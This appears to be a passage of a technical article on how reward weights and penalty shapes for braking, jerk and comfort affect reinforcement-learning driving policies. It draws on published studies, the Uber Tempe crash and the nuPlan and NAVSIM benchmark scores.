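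Chae and colleagues warn that if the collision and braking penalties are out of balance, "the agent becomes either too conservative or reckless". Removing one part of their formula is enough to cause either problem. If we remove the constant 100 from the collision penalty, hitting the pedestrian at 15 m/s incurs only 2.25 points, less than any stop in the table. If we instead remove the part of the braking penalty that grows with distance, every stop from 15 m/s incurs 1.5 points, whatever the distance. The car would then gain by stopping whenever the chance of a crash was above about 1.5%, and nothing would discourage it from stopping 75 metres away for someone standing on the pavement.

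The constants Chae and colleagues settled on worked well in simulation. The pedestrian crossed in half of the training drives and stayed put in the rest. Crashes soon became so rare that the agent did not see enough of them to learn reliably, and its performance kept fluctuating. They therefore stored past crashes in a separate memory and replayed some of them at every update. With this change, training stabilized after about 2,000 episodes.

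Chae and colleagues then tested the agent 10,000 times at each of 16 warning times. The warning time is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian without braking, measured from when the pedestrian steps out. The car never hit the pedestrian when the warning time was 1.5 seconds or more. The collision rate was 0.74% at 1.3 seconds, 18.85% at 1.1 seconds and 61.29% at 0.9 seconds. The researchers attribute these collisions to the car going too fast for even full braking to stop it in time. This is plausible for the fastest cars, since a full stop from 60 km/h takes 14 metres and a warning of 0.9 seconds leaves only 12 metres before the safety line.

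The agent also never stopped unnecessarily for pedestrians who stayed on the pavement. It passed simulated versions of the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h.

In the one drive that the paper shows in detail, the car started braking about 20 metres from the pedestrian, weakly at first and then strongly, and stopped about 5 metres short. Most passengers would prefer the reverse, but this pattern is what one would expect from a reward that penalizes braking less as the car gets closer.

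### One slowdown under three penalties

Most braking penalties depend on how hard the car brakes, not on where it brakes. The shape of the penalty determines whether the car should brake gently for a long time or hard for a short time.

A car slowing from 15 to 5 m/s takes 5 seconds and 50 metres at 2 m/s², or 2 seconds and 20 metres at 5 m/s². The total penalties in the table are the penalty per second multiplied by the number of seconds.

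| Penalty per second | 2 m/s² for 5 s | 5 m/s² for 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration squared | 20 | 50 |
| Deceleration | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of deceleration | 7.1 | 4.5 |

The squared penalty favours the long, gentle slowdown and the square root favours the short, hard one. The reason is that the duration shrinks in proportion as the braking gets harder. If the penalty per second is the deceleration b raised to a power p, the total is

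(speed lost) × b^(p − 1)

This rises with b if p is greater than 1 and falls if p is less than 1.

When p is exactly 1, the total penalty is just the speed lost, however hard the car brakes. Other terms then determine how hard it brakes, and they usually favour hard braking. The car that brakes at 5 m/s² can cover the first 30 metres at full speed, so it finishes the same 50 metres in 4 seconds instead of 5. Discounting also favours it, because its penalties come later. A proportional penalty does discourage slowing down at all, but a car can avoid slowing down by never speeding up.

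A squared penalty on braking can make an emergency stop score worse than a crash. A stop from 15 m/s at 9 m/s² lasts 1.7 seconds and incurs 135 penalty points, compared with 30 for a stop at 2 m/s². If the collision penalty is 50, the car is penalized more for stopping than for crashing. Multiplying the braking penalty by 0.1 reduces the emergency stop to 13.5 points, but it also reduces the difference between everyday stops at 2 m/s² and 3 m/s² to only 1.5 points. A modest progress term could outweigh that difference, and the car would then brake more sharply in everyday driving.

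### Flat deductions above a threshold

Several recent self-play systems limit the penalty for an emergency stop by deducting a fixed amount whenever braking exceeds a threshold. Rowe and colleagues deduct up to 0.05 points for each time step in which the car accelerates or brakes at more than 3 m/s², and up to 0.05 more if its jerk exceeds 5 m/s³. Distelzweig and colleagues use the same two thresholds.

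A flat deduction is an extreme case of a penalty that levels off. Suppose the car loses c points for every 0.1 seconds it brakes harder than 3 m/s², and it has to stop from 15 m/s.

| Braking (m/s²) | Time (s) | Distance (m) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 4.8 | 36.3 | 48c |
| 6 | 2.5 | 18.8 | 25c |
| 9 | 1.7 | 12.5 | 17c |

When the car has enough room, the penalty gives it a good reason to brake at 3 m/s² or less, but no reason to prefer a much more comfortable 1 m/s² to 3 m/s². The penalty is largest just above 3 m/s² and shrinks as the car brakes harder.

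This matters whenever the car has slightly too little room to stop without a penalty. With 30 metres left, braking at a steady 3.75 m/s² would stop it in 4 seconds and incur a penalty of 40c. The penalty falls to 9c if the car brakes at 3 m/s², which is not penalised, until it slows to about 8 m/s, and then brakes at 9 m/s² for the last 0.9 seconds. A policy that fully exploits the formula would therefore replace a slightly firm stop with a gentle one that ends violently. A jerk penalty may discourage this, but a flat jerk deduction adds little because the car exceeds the jerk limit for only a few time steps.

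The flat deduction does keep the penalty for emergency braking well below the penalty for a crash. At the settings that Rowe and colleagues use after training, the car loses 4.5 points for hitting something at 15 m/s. Their training uses time steps of 0.3 seconds, so a stop from that speed at 5 m/s² exceeds the threshold for about ten steps and loses 0.5 points. The policy controls the car by choosing its jerk, and it has two options for braking harder. The gentler one changes the acceleration at 4 m/s³, which is within the jerk limit. The other changes it at 15 m/s³, which reaches 5 m/s² in about a third of a second and adds one or two deductions.

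These figures depend on the time step. Rowe and colleagues multiply several other terms, including the one for speed, by the length of the step, so that those terms add up to the same total per second at any step length. They do not do this for the comfort term, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, the penalty for the same stop would be 1.5 points instead of 0.5 under the same formula.

### What happened when researchers softened the penalty

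A flat deduction also gives the agent no warning as it approaches the threshold. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) compared a flat penalty with one that rises gradually.

To simulate realistic traffic, they trained a policy to imitate drivers recorded on Highway 101 in California. Part of its reward came from a second network, which learned to tell the policy's driving from human driving and scored the policy on how human its driving looked. The rest was penalties for colliding, leaving the road and braking hard. In the fixed version, the policy lost R points for colliding or leaving the road, and half of R for braking at 3 m/s² or more. In the gradual version, the braking penalty rose linearly from zero at 2 m/s² to half of R at 3 m/s², and the penalty for leaving the road began half a metre before the edge.

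If several penalties applied at once, only the largest counted. A car that braked hard while colliding therefore lost no extra points for braking. This removes part of the conflict between comfort and safety.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried values of R up to 5,000 and kept the best for each version, which was 2,000 for the fixed penalties and 1,000 for the gradual ones.

| Braking (m/s²) | Fixed penalty | Gradual penalty |
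|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 250 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 450 |
| 3 or more | 1,000 | 500 |

In tests, copies of each policy replaced 100 cars in a recorded traffic scene and drove for 20 seconds. With either set of penalties, the cars collided, left the road and braked hard less often than cars trained by imitation alone. The hard-braking rates appear only in a bar chart, without figures. The policy with gradual penalties also stayed closer to the real drivers' speeds and positions than the one with fixed penalties did.

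That is some evidence for softening, but it does not isolate the effect of the braking penalty's shape, because the gradual version also halved the maximum penalty and softened the penalty for leaving the road. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained three policies for each setting and kept the best, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck.

A gradual penalty should still be easier to learn from. Suppose a policy in training brakes at 2.5 m/s² on average, with a typical random variation of 0.5 m/s² either way. With the fixed penalty, only about one braking action in six crosses the threshold, and the others provide no signal that gentler braking would make a penalty less likely. With the gradual penalty, most actions bring a penalty that reflects how hard the car braked.

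The mathematical part of their paper suggests a limit on how strict a penalty should be. If a penalty effectively bans an action, the policy can no longer reproduce human driving that includes it. Banning driving off the road is not a problem, because motorway drivers almost never do it, but drivers do sometimes have to brake harder than 3 m/s².

*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* softens its penalties differently, by making them level off. Besides the fourth-root penalty on jerk, it has a square-root penalty on acceleration. It divides braking by the 4 m/s² maximum and speeding up by the 2 m/s² maximum before taking the square root. As a result, the penalty per time step, before weighting, is 0.71 points for accelerating at 1 m/s² and 0.5 for braking at 1 m/s². The researchers wanted this asymmetry because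 human drivers also respond more strongly when a gap is closing than when it is opening.

With the square root, a harder stop gets a smaller total penalty, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. With the study's weight of 0.3 and time steps of 0.04 seconds, the penalty for a stop from 15 m/s is 56 points at 1 m/s², 40 at 2 m/s² and 28 at 4 m/s². Taken alone, this term penalises a stop least when the car brakes as hard as it can.

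The trained cars nevertheless drove fairly smoothly. The researchers trained one policy with DDPG and another with SAC, two standard learning algorithms, and tested both behind 63 vehicles recorded in Athens. Neither policy collided. In a separate simulated test, the car in front braked to a halt twice, first at 6 m/s² and then at 5 m/s². Both policies stopped about 2 metres behind it, although they could brake at no more than 4 m/s².

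The two policies differed greatly in comfort, however, even though they had the same reward function. The average jerk was 0.63 m/s³ with DDPG and 3.25 m/s³ with SAC. (The paper also states that jerk was below a comfortable 1.5 m/s³ only 9.52% of the time with DDPG. This cannot be right if the average was 0.63, so 9.52% is probably the share of time above the limit.) The shape of a penalty is therefore only one influence on how a car drives, and the choice of learning algorithm seems to have mattered a great deal in this study.

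The study's emergency rule, which overrides the policy when the gap is too short, makes the results even harder to interpret because it takes over very close to the gap at which the reward is highest. At 15 m/s, that gap is 24.5 metres. The rule takes over below 22.5 metres if both cars are doing 15 m/s, and below 26.1 metres if the car in front is doing 14 m/s. In the second case, a car at the ideal gap would already be braking fully. The paper does not report how often the rule took over, and the absence of collisions may be due as much to the rule as to the reward.

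Softening the penalty can therefore solve two problems. A penalty that starts gradually gives the agent a usable signal before it reaches the limit, and one that stops growing steeply doesn't become so large that the agent avoids emergency braking. But if the penalty levels off completely, harder braking incurs a smaller total penalty than moderate braking.

A designer could avoid that with a penalty that is squared for ordinary braking and linear above a threshold. If the threshold were 3 m/s², the penalty per second would be b² up to that point and 6b − 9 beyond it. The total penalty for a stop from 15 m/s would then be 30 points at 2 m/s², 45 at 3 m/s² and 75 at 9 m/s². Gentler braking would always receive a lower penalty, and no stop from that speed could exceed 90 points, whereas the purely squared penalty reaches 135 at 9 m/s². None of the studies above tested this shape, so its advantage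 has only been calculated so far.

Someone would also still have to choose its threshold. Bhattacharyya and colleagues start their penalty at 2 m/s², while Rowe and colleagues start theirs at 3 m/s². In tests by Carlowitz and colleagues, passengers accepted 3.5 m/s² when they could see a pedestrian, which suggests that no single threshold is right for every stop.

### The Tempe crash

Some designers keep emergencies out of the reward function and handle them with fixed rules. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a motorway policy to minimise changes of speed and lane, and added rules meant to ensure that the car is never responsible for a crash. Rules also need thresholds, and a badly chosen threshold can do more harm in a rule than in a penalty, because a large enough danger can outweigh a penalty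 but cannot override a rule.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's engineers had written limits on braking and jerk into the software's motion planner as rules. The crash was therefore not the result of a learned reward, but it shows what such limits can do in an emergency.

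According to the NTSB, the software treated a hazard as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, rather than using maximum braking to make the crash less severe.

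Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the system treated a situation as an emergency only if braking within its set limits could not resolve it. After another second without braking, braking within those limits could be enough only if the hazard had moved out of the way or had never been there.

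The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time. As a result, it did not detect until 1.2 seconds before the impact that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her. The car was then travelling at about 70 km/h. The delay took up the next second, and the car hit her at 63 km/h. It had slowed mainly because of a planned right turn.

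The jerk limit was the stricter of the two. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the car had left. Stopping from 70 km/h takes about 40 metres within both limits, or 27 metres if the brakes reach 7 m/s² at once. The car had roughly 22 metres. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, or to about 37 km/h with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ and the same braking limit.

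The braking limits were only part of what went wrong. The software failed to predict the woman's path for more than four seconds, during which moderate braking would have been enough. The operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking off whenever Uber's software was driving.

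A reward function can deal with false alarms without a fixed delay. With the constants of Chae and colleagues, the penalty is about 4 points for a stop at 5.9 m/s² and about 100 for a crash, so braking gives the higher expected reward when the chance of a crash exceeds roughly 4%. A policy trained on that reward would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the size of the braking penalty would determine how often.

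After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision. The company told the NTSB that these changes had not increased hard braking for false alarms, though by then it was testing its cars at no more than 40 km/h.

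## Why are the weights arbitrary?

A weight is an exchange rate between quantities with different units, and the task of driving does not determine it. Physics determines how much jerk a stop produces and how long it takes, but not how many extra seconds a passenger should accept for a smoother stop. Designers have to choose that number, and in practice they try values until the trained car drives acceptably.

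The car-following model of Hart and colleagues shows what such a rate looks like. Its largest reward for keeping the right gap equals its penalty for a jerk of j when

0.004 × (j/2)² = 0.5, so j ≈ 22 m/s³

With these weights, the reward for one step of perfect following offsets the penalty for one step of jerk at 22 m/s³. If the jerk weight were 0.008, the figure would be 16 m/s³, and neither figure is based on anything about cars or passengers.

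Some published weights imply strange trade-offs between comfort and time. In *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Li and Chan (2019) trained a simulated car to merge onto a motorway from a ramp. Their reward deducts 0.5 points per time step for each m/s² of acceleration, and 0.05 points for each second that passes. Under this reward, one time step at 1 m/s² is as bad as ten seconds of delay. Their second policy, for changing lanes, also puts a weight of 0.5 on yaw acceleration, which is how quickly the car's rate of turning changes. Because the units differ, the two weights of 0.5 aren't comparable. The researchers say they tuned the weights by hand over multiple training episodes.

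Some things that matter in driving are hard to express in any unit. Knox and colleagues tried to write reward terms for obeying the law and for the passenger's experience. The penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, time lost in court and perhaps prison, with no obvious conversion between them. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes later than they would like, even if the stop is safe. A designer could measure passengers' experience by asking for ratings or by checking whether they use the service again, but the two measures may disagree.

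### Trial and error

Knox and colleagues corresponded with the teams behind ten driving papers, and eight teams described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a policy on it, and then adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the policy. The practice is common outside driving too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

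Trial and error helps because most people find it easier to recognise bad driving than to say how large the penalty for a jolt should be. Watching the trained car also exposes gross mistakes, such as a reward that the car can collect by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of this sort in published driving rewards, and they think trial and error may be the reason.

Knox and colleagues object in principle that a reward function defines the problem, so a designer should not adjust it to suit one candidate solution. They also object on practical grounds that the weights may overfit, meaning that they work only under the conditions of the tuning. Weights that suit one learning algorithm may not suit another, in which case a comparison between the two favours the one used for tuning. The length of training also matters. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically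 train for longer on the final reward function than on earlier candidates. A longer run gives the policy time to find ways of earning reward that the short runs never revealed.

They accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping rewards this way, because they aid learning and are not part of the goal. A designer may also change the reward after watching the car if what they see changes their idea of good driving. For example, someone who sees a car rock gently back and forth might realise that low jerk can be unpleasant too, and start to penalise it. Raising the jerk weight because one algorithm keeps producing rough policies would not qualify.

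Booth and colleagues tested how serious the overfitting can be in a small grid world rather than on a road. The agent has 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers ranked 5,196 such functions by how well the agents trained on them achieved the true goal. When they changed the discount factor, the algorithm or its learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the agent, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones.

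They also challenged 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world. Of these, 68% overfit the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the behaviour they intended. Many had scored each situation by how good it seemed, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time. The square-root braking penalty in the traffic-light study has the same weakness, because it deducts more per time step for a harder stop but less in total.

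Results from a grid world are weak evidence about driving on roads. Still, a driving reward with a dozen constants can be overfit in more ways than one with four, and the large difference in jerk between the two algorithms in the traffic-light study is a hint that overfitting also occurs in driving.

### Other numbers that act as weights

Even a designer with a good reason for every weight could undo the choice with other numbers in the formula.

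Hart and colleagues divide jerk by a "comfortable jerk" of 2 m/s³, square the result and multiply it by a weight of 0.004. The penalty per time step is therefore 0.001 × j², where j is the jerk. Halving the comfortable jerk to 1 m/s³ would quadruple the penalty, just as raising the weight to 0.016 would. Published jerk limits differ widely, so the constant is not an established fact about passengers. With the 4.13 m/s³ that CaRL uses in the nuPlan simulator, the penalty would be about a quarter as large. With the 30 m/s³ that it uses in CARLA, it would be 1/225 as large.

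The effect of the weights also depends on the time step. Halving it doubles the penalty for changing the braking in a single step, relative to the gap term. The jerk doubles, so the squared penalty quadruples, while the gap term is added twice as often and so contributes twice as much per second.

| Time step (s) | Jerk when braking goes from 0 to 9 m/s² in one step (m/s³) | Penalty | Maximum gap reward per second | Seconds of perfect following needed to make up for it |
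|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 8.1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 180 | 32.4 | 10 | 3.2 |

If the car takes half a second to build up its braking, the jerk is 18 m/s³ with either step length and the relative penalty stays the same. So the shorter step makes the reward harsher only on abrupt actions. It also makes any one-off penalty smaller relative to the reward that accumulates step by step. A collision penalty of 50 points would equal the reward for ten seconds of perfect following with steps of 0.1 seconds, but only five seconds with steps of 0.05 seconds.

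The discount factor γ also shifts the balance, because it sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. A common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is 1/(1 − γ) time steps. In the model of Hart and colleagues, γ is 0.95 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so this horizon is 20 steps, or 2 seconds. A comfortable stop from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² takes far longer, 7.5 seconds.

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 would make an event 5 seconds away count for 61% of its full amount instead of 8%. If a car is deciding whether to speed up now but will then have to brake in 5 seconds, this change has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the weight on braking by about eight.

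Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to learning that should not be part of the definition of a task with a natural end. But the car is trained to maximize the discounted return, so the discount factor affects how it drives. Papers often omit it. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

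The way episodes end determines whether adding the same number to the reward at every step changes which policy is best. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If an episode ends when the car arrives, a positive constant rewards longer trips and a negative one penalizes them.

| Drive | Time steps | Comfort penalties | Return | Return with 0.1 deducted per step | Return with 0.1 added per step |
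|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 300 | 5 | 95 | 65 | 125 |
| Gentle | 400 | 1 | 99 | 59 | 139 |

The gentle drive scores higher under the original reward, but the brisk one scores higher after the deduction. Adding a constant number of points at every step rewards the car for taking longer, while Wang, Li and Chan deduct a constant 0.05 points per second. A crash usually ends the episode too, so such a constant can also make crashing more or less attractive.

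Overlapping terms have a similar effect. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Similarly, a reward might penalize hard braking three times, for deceleration, jerk and a short time to collision. The reward's designer may have chosen each weight carefully without considering the combined penalty.

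### Changes that do no harm

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Only the ratios between the weights affect this ranking, so a reward function with four weighted terms has three free choices. The scale of the reward may still affect training. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate make an algorithm less likely to settle on a policy in the time available.

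There is also a safe way to add hints. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation a number Φ, its potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Over a whole drive, the potential of each situation between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If every final situation has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(first situation), which is the same whatever the car does. For methods with this guarantee, Knox and colleagues refer designers to a small body of work that includes a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

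Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination in metres, without discounting. A car that starts 100 metres away gains a point for every metre forward and loses one for every metre back, so it has gained 100 by the time it arrives. If the episode ends with the car 40 metres short, it has gained 60 points, and it gets the other 40 in the last step, when the potential goes from −40 to zero. The total is 100 in both cases, so the hints show the car which way to go without making any policy better or worse.

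An ordinary progress reward leaves out that last term, so the car that stops short gets 60 points and the one that arrives gets 100. The 40-point difference is a real preference for arriving, which the designer has to weigh against comfort and safety.

A reward for staying near the lane centre does not cancel either. The car collects it at every step it stays there, and never recovers what it loses by moving over to give a cyclist room. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely contained shaping rewards, but none of the eight separated these from the true reward or discussed whether they changed the best policy. One, about a car in a racing game, acknowledged that the car took poor lines partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

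Passengers care about jerk, so there may be a right weight for it, even if that weight is unknown and varies between people. Hardly anyone cares about the lane centre for its own sake, so a weight on lane position can make training easier or harder but has no correct value outside the safe forms of shaping.

### Policies that no weights select

Suppose training could produce three policies with these scores for progress and comfort. The weight on progress is w and the weight on comfort is 1 − w.

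| Policy | Progress | Comfort | Weighted sum, w = 0.49 | Weighted sum, w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Smooth | 0 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The balanced policy scores 4 whatever the weights are, and the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy optimal. As w passes one half, the optimal policy switches from the smooth one to the fast one. A designer who finds the smooth car too slow and raises w slightly past one half therefore gets a car with no comfort at all.

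A weighted sum can still select some compromises. If the balanced policy scored 6 on both counts, the sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum misses a policy only if that policy lies below the straight line between two others on a plot of progress against comfort. In driving, this seems most likely where the choice is all or nothing, such as overtaking a lorry or staying behind it. When the car can vary something continuously, such as its following distance, some weights will often select an intermediate policy.

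One can argue that the sum is right to reject the balanced policy. A car that chooses between the fast policy and the smooth one by coin toss before each drive averages 5 for progress and 5 for comfort, which beats the balanced policy's 4 and 4. This is a good argument for a taxi company that cares only about averages over thousands of drives.

The mixture does not help individual passengers, because each drive follows only one of the two policies. Half the passengers get a ride with no comfort, and the other half get one with no progress. If passengers judge a ride by its worse aspect, the balanced policy is worth 4 to each of them, while the mixture is worth nothing to anyone. Alternating between the two styles during a drive would bring each passenger closer to the average, but every switch could add a jolt.

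Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single term. Suppose one car always stops halfway to the destination, while another completes half of its trips and never sets out on the rest. Both earn the same total reward if reward is proportional to progress, but the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes. They add that a sum may be the wrong form if success means both reaching the destination and avoiding a collision.

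### Benchmark scores

The scores of established benchmarks also contain weights, so developers can't avoid the choice of weights by training on them. Researchers have copied the same few numbers from one project to the next.

The weights go back to nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional. In *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe its score for simulated driving. The score starts with a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). That average is then multiplied by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving into oncoming traffic and making too little progress. Any of these factors can reduce the score to zero.

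Dauner and colleagues entered nuPlan's 2023 competition with a planner that generates 15 possible paths and picks the one with the highest score. Its scoring function used nuPlan's weights but dropped the speed-limit term, which left weights of 5, 5 and 2. The planner won, and the NAVSIM benchmark then adopted its scoring function, as *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) explains.

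The comfort limits have a clearer origin than the weights. According to the documentation of the nuplan-devkit, the software behind the benchmark, Motional set them by examining the driving of human experts. A drive gets full marks for comfort if it stays within all of these limits throughout, and none otherwise:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
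| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Rate of turning | 0.95 rad/s |
| Change in the rate of turning | 1.93 rad/s² |

NAVSIM uses the same limits, which describe the range of what experts do rather than what passengers like. The braking limit is about twice the level that felt "Terrible" to people in de Winkel and colleagues' moving simulator. The documentation lists the weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2 without deriving them.

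In NAVSIM, a plan that fails on comfort loses 2/12 of its score, as much as it would lose by making 40% less progress. The value of that 40% in metres depends on the scene, because NAVSIM measures progress as a share of what a safe reference planner could achieve. On an open road, where the reference planner could cover 40 metres in the four seconds of the plan, failing on comfort is equivalent to losing 16 metres. In slow traffic, where the planner could cover only 10 metres, it is equivalent to losing 4. Comfort is therefore worth four times as many metres on the open road as in slow traffic, and nobody seems to have chosen this difference deliberately.

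Later benchmarks kept the weights of 5 and 2 but changed which measures are averaged. The second version of NAVSIM has two comfort measures and a lane-keeping measure, each with a weight of 2, so comfort makes up a quarter of the average. HUGSIM, a benchmark described in *Latent-WAM* (2026), takes progress out of the average and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed. Comfort still has a weight of 2, but it makes up 2/7 of the average, or 29%, compared with 12.5% in nuPlan.

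These numbers are still in use. *ReactDrive* (2026) evaluates its planner with the default NAVSIM weights, and *PlanWAM* (2026) uses the official NAVSIM scorer to rate every path its planner proposes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains its planner on alternatives to the recorded human path, using the benchmark's component scores as targets.

Such training does little for comfort if almost every plan already passes the test. In NAVSIM, a car that continues straight at constant speed scores 100 out of 100 for comfort, and human drivers score 99.9. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight planners, all of which scored at least 99.9. The comfort term therefore adds almost the same two-twelfths to each planner's average. A larger weight would hardly change the ranking, and a planner that brakes at 2 m/s² scores no higher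 for comfort than one that brakes at 4 m/s², since both pass.

The study's results also cast doubt on the equal weights for progress and time to collision. NAVSIM scores a plan against recorded traffic that does not react to the car. Wang and colleagues checked how well its component scores predicted results on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark in which other vehicles do react. The rank correlation was 0.83 for progress and 0.59 for time to collision, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A formula without comfort or time to collision predicted the Bench2Drive ranking as well as the full NAVSIM score did, with a correlation of 0.90. The comparison covered only eight planners, so it is weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

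One of the eight, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used here lists slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the cause is uncertain. The choice of version also affects scores considerably. Another planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 73.9 on this version and 65.9 on the one that counts slow driving in the score.

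The stricter version has no weighted sum, but it still sets how much each fault counts relative to the others. It multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.7 for each instance of driving too slowly. Two instances of slow driving multiply the score by 0.49, so they lower it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

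## How much does driving change when a weight changes?

Changing a weight can have no measurable effect, or it can cut a car's successful drives by more than half. The effect depends on the task, the weight, and whether researchers retrain the policy afterward. Few studies change one weight and hold the rest fixed, and the ones below all did so in simulation.

### Recovering from a skid

The largest effect comes from an emergency manoeuvre. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) trained a simulated car to recover from a skid and steer around obstacles. The car enters a slippery three-lane road at 70 km/h, and a sideways force knocks its rear out of line. Up to two obstacles stand 30 to 70 metres ahead, too close to avoid by braking alone. Their algorithm, QC-SAC, combines reinforcement learning with imitation of 200 drives by a human.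 It imitates the human only where it estimates that the human's action was better than the policy's own.

The reward for each time step of 0.05 seconds is

r = 0.8 × r_safe + 0.2 × r_progress + 0.2 × r_aux + r_end

The safety term runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the nearest obstacle or road edge ahead is 5 metres away. The progress term is the distance covered along the original path, in metres. The auxiliary term, which is partly a comfort term, adds up scores for staying near that path, keeping acceleration low, turning the steering wheel slowly, and limiting side slip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going). The last term, which has no adjustable weight, gives 50 points when the car has been stable for five seconds and deducts 50 if the car crashes, spins or leaves the road.

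Lee and Kong changed one weight at a time, retrained the policy and tested it on 100 random drives. The result for the original weights comes from 500 drives.

| Change | Safety | Progress | Auxiliary | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81.8 |
| Less safety | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 78 |
| More safety | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 65 |
| Less progress | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 59 |
| More progress | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 73 |
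| Less auxiliary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38 |
| More auxiliary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 66 |

Halving the auxiliary weight lowered the success rate about as much as making the road 20% more slippery, which cut the original policy's success rate to 37%. Lee and Kong suggest that the car needs the stabilising terms to recover safely, but that too much weight on them restricts the necessary steering corrections. They say that too little weight on progress leaves the car without enough incentive to complete the manoeuvre. They do not say which of the four auxiliary scores mattered most, but side slip seems the most likely, since the car succeeds only by bringing it below 1 degree.

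Raising the safety weight lowered the success rate, and Lee and Kong think it made the car too cautious in the middle of the skid. The reward formula makes this plausible. When the nearest obstacle or road edge is 7 metres away, the safety term gives 0.19 points per step, as much as the progress term gives at 70 km/h. The higher weight raises this to 0.29, which rewards the car more for keeping its distance, but leaves the penalty for a crash at 50.

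Changing one weight changes its ratio to both of the others. Success rates were 65%, 59% and 38% in the three settings that gave distance from obstacles more weight relative to another term, and 78%, 73% and 66% in the three that gave it less. These results hint that the original weights already emphasize distance about as much as the task allows, though six settings are too few to be sure.

In 87 of the original policy's 91 failures, obstacles completely blocked the direction in which the car was skidding, so no policy could have succeeded. The best possible success rate was therefore about 83%, and the original policy had almost reached it. This left almost no room for other weights to do better, though the experiment could still show that they did worse.

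Luck in the test drives also affects the success rates. A policy exactly as good as the original would score 78% or lower in about one in five batches of 100 drives, so halving the safety weight may have had no effect. The other five drops are too large to explain this way, but luck in training could still have contributed to them, because Lee and Kong report a single success rate for each setting and do not say how many policies they trained to get it.

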